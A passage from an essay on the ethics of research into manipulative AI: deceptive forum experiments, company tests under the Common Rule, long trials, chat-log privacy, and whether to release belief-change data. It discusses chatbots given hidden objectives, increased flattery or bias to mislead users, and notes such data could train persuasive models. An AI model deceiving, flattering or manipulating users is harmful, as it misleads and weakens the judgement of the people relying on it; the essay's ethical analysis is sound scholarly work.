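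A less deceptive study might have been possible with the moderators' agreement. The moderators could have announced that a university would post some AI comments during the coming year, without saying when, and let members opt out. This would have made people a little more suspicious but given them a choice. The experiment also did not test any safeguard, so it gave the people it deceived no evidence about how to protect themselves.

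### When companies test on their users

Companies often give a new version of a product to a random group of users and compare that group with everyone else. Users may have agreed to this only in the terms of service, and they may never learn which version they had. In 2012, Facebook altered the emotional tone of 689,003 people's news feeds for a week to see whether their own posts would change. When the results caused an outcry in 2014, the journal that published them noted that Facebook, as a private company, was not obliged to follow the Common Rule.

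The Common Rule defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, so a test that a company runs only to improve its own product may not count. A company and a federally funded university team could make the same change to a chatbot, and only the university team would need to follow the rule.

Companies can argue that they are allowed to release a new version to all their users at once, so giving it to only half of them exposes fewer people and reveals problems sooner. This argument works well for testing a new warning that the company expects to help. It doesn't justify adding a hidden objective, or increasing flattery to see whether people stay longer, because the company shouldn't do those things to all its users either. Whoever runs them, tests of changes that might weaken people's judgement should have independent reviewers, a rule for stopping early and published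 results.

### What long studies ask of people

A months-long trial might assign people to a tool that weakens their skills. If they already use a similar chatbot every day, the trial may add little risk. Giving the tool to people who have never used a chatbot, or to pupils before an important exam, is harder to defend. The Common Rule exempts research on normal educational practices only if the research is unlikely to harm pupils' chance to learn required material. Bastani and colleagues found that pupils who practised with a plain chat window did worse in a later exam than pupils without AI, so a new trial of a similar tool could hardly qualify.

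Researchers can reduce the risk by testing skills during the trial and stopping an arm that falls too far behind. They should set the threshold in advance, since repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. They can also offer catch-up lessons at the end. The consent form can promise to tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. If another team showed halfway through that a similar tool harms learning, participants should hear about it even if some then leave.

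Researchers may also have to withhold a safeguard that could help. This is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether it works, because the people who receive it may turn out worse off. If it does work, the control group can receive it when the trial ends, or earlier if the researchers stagger its introduction.

The Common Rule exempts some reuse of existing private data, such as chat logs, if researchers record it so that they can't readily identify anyone, don't contact the people concerned and don't try to re-identify them. Removing names may not prevent identification, because someone who describes their illness, employer and divorce over six months may be easy to recognise. Chat logs also contain details about partners and colleagues who never agreed to the study.

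A study of checking habits may not need the text of participants' conversations. A browser extension could count each participant's checks and send the researchers only the totals. If researchers do need the text, they can let participants delete conversations and set a date for destroying the rest. But collecting less text makes it harder to notice a participant in danger. Researchers who receive only totals would miss messages about suicide, even when they might have been able to help. Participants should know before they join whether anyone is watching for emergencies.

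### Should researchers publish data on what manipulates people?

Akbulut and colleagues have shared their test materials and aim to release their data, and Smith and colleagues list their dataset of categorised user replies among their contributions. Other teams could use such data to check the results, build monitors and write better warnings, but someone could also use it to train a more manipulative chatbot. Conversations paired with measurements of how far each person's belief moved would be especially useful for such training, because they show which conversations changed people's beliefs.

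Under the Common Rule, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among a study's risks. A board may therefore approve an experiment without asking whether the data would help a fraudster. Researchers, funders and journals have to consider that risk.

Some study data are safer to share than others. A list of manipulative tactics would give a fraudster little help, because such lists already exist and the tactics an assistant uses have been poor predictors of its influence. Average results and details of safeguards are also fairly safe to publish, and users benefit from them. Full transcripts with individual belief changes are riskier, and researchers could limit access to teams that agree not to train persuasive models on them. Even the DISARM replies might help a manipulator see how people push back, although the same messages could help improve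 monitors and honest assistants.

### Are these studies worth doing?

The case against studies that deceive participants is that participants bear risks to solve a problem they did not create. Participants can't give fully informed consent, debriefing may not fully correct their false beliefs, and companies may ignore the results or use them to make their products more persuasive. An ethics board can limit the risk to each person, but it can't guarantee that anyone will benefit.

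On the other hand, people already take advice from assistants that can mislead them, and no ethics board reviews most of those conversations. Without experiments, companies and governments would have to guess which safeguards work. They might rely on a disclaimer that has no effect, or a warning that makes people reject good medical advice. A volunteer who uses a biased chatbot for 20 minutes and is then told about the bias faces much less risk than someone who uses one for a year and never learns of it.

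The disagreement depends largely on how much risk a study adds to what participants already face in ordinary life, and on whether its results could change the protections people have. A short trial of a safeguard seems justified if it uses invented products, recruits adults who have agreed that they may be deceived, and measures their beliefs again after debriefing. Trying to induce delusions or emotional dependence in vulnerable people does not seem justified, however useful the results would be. For long studies, the most defensible approach is to add safeguards to assistants that people already use, so that nobody spends months exposed to a threat that researchers planted.
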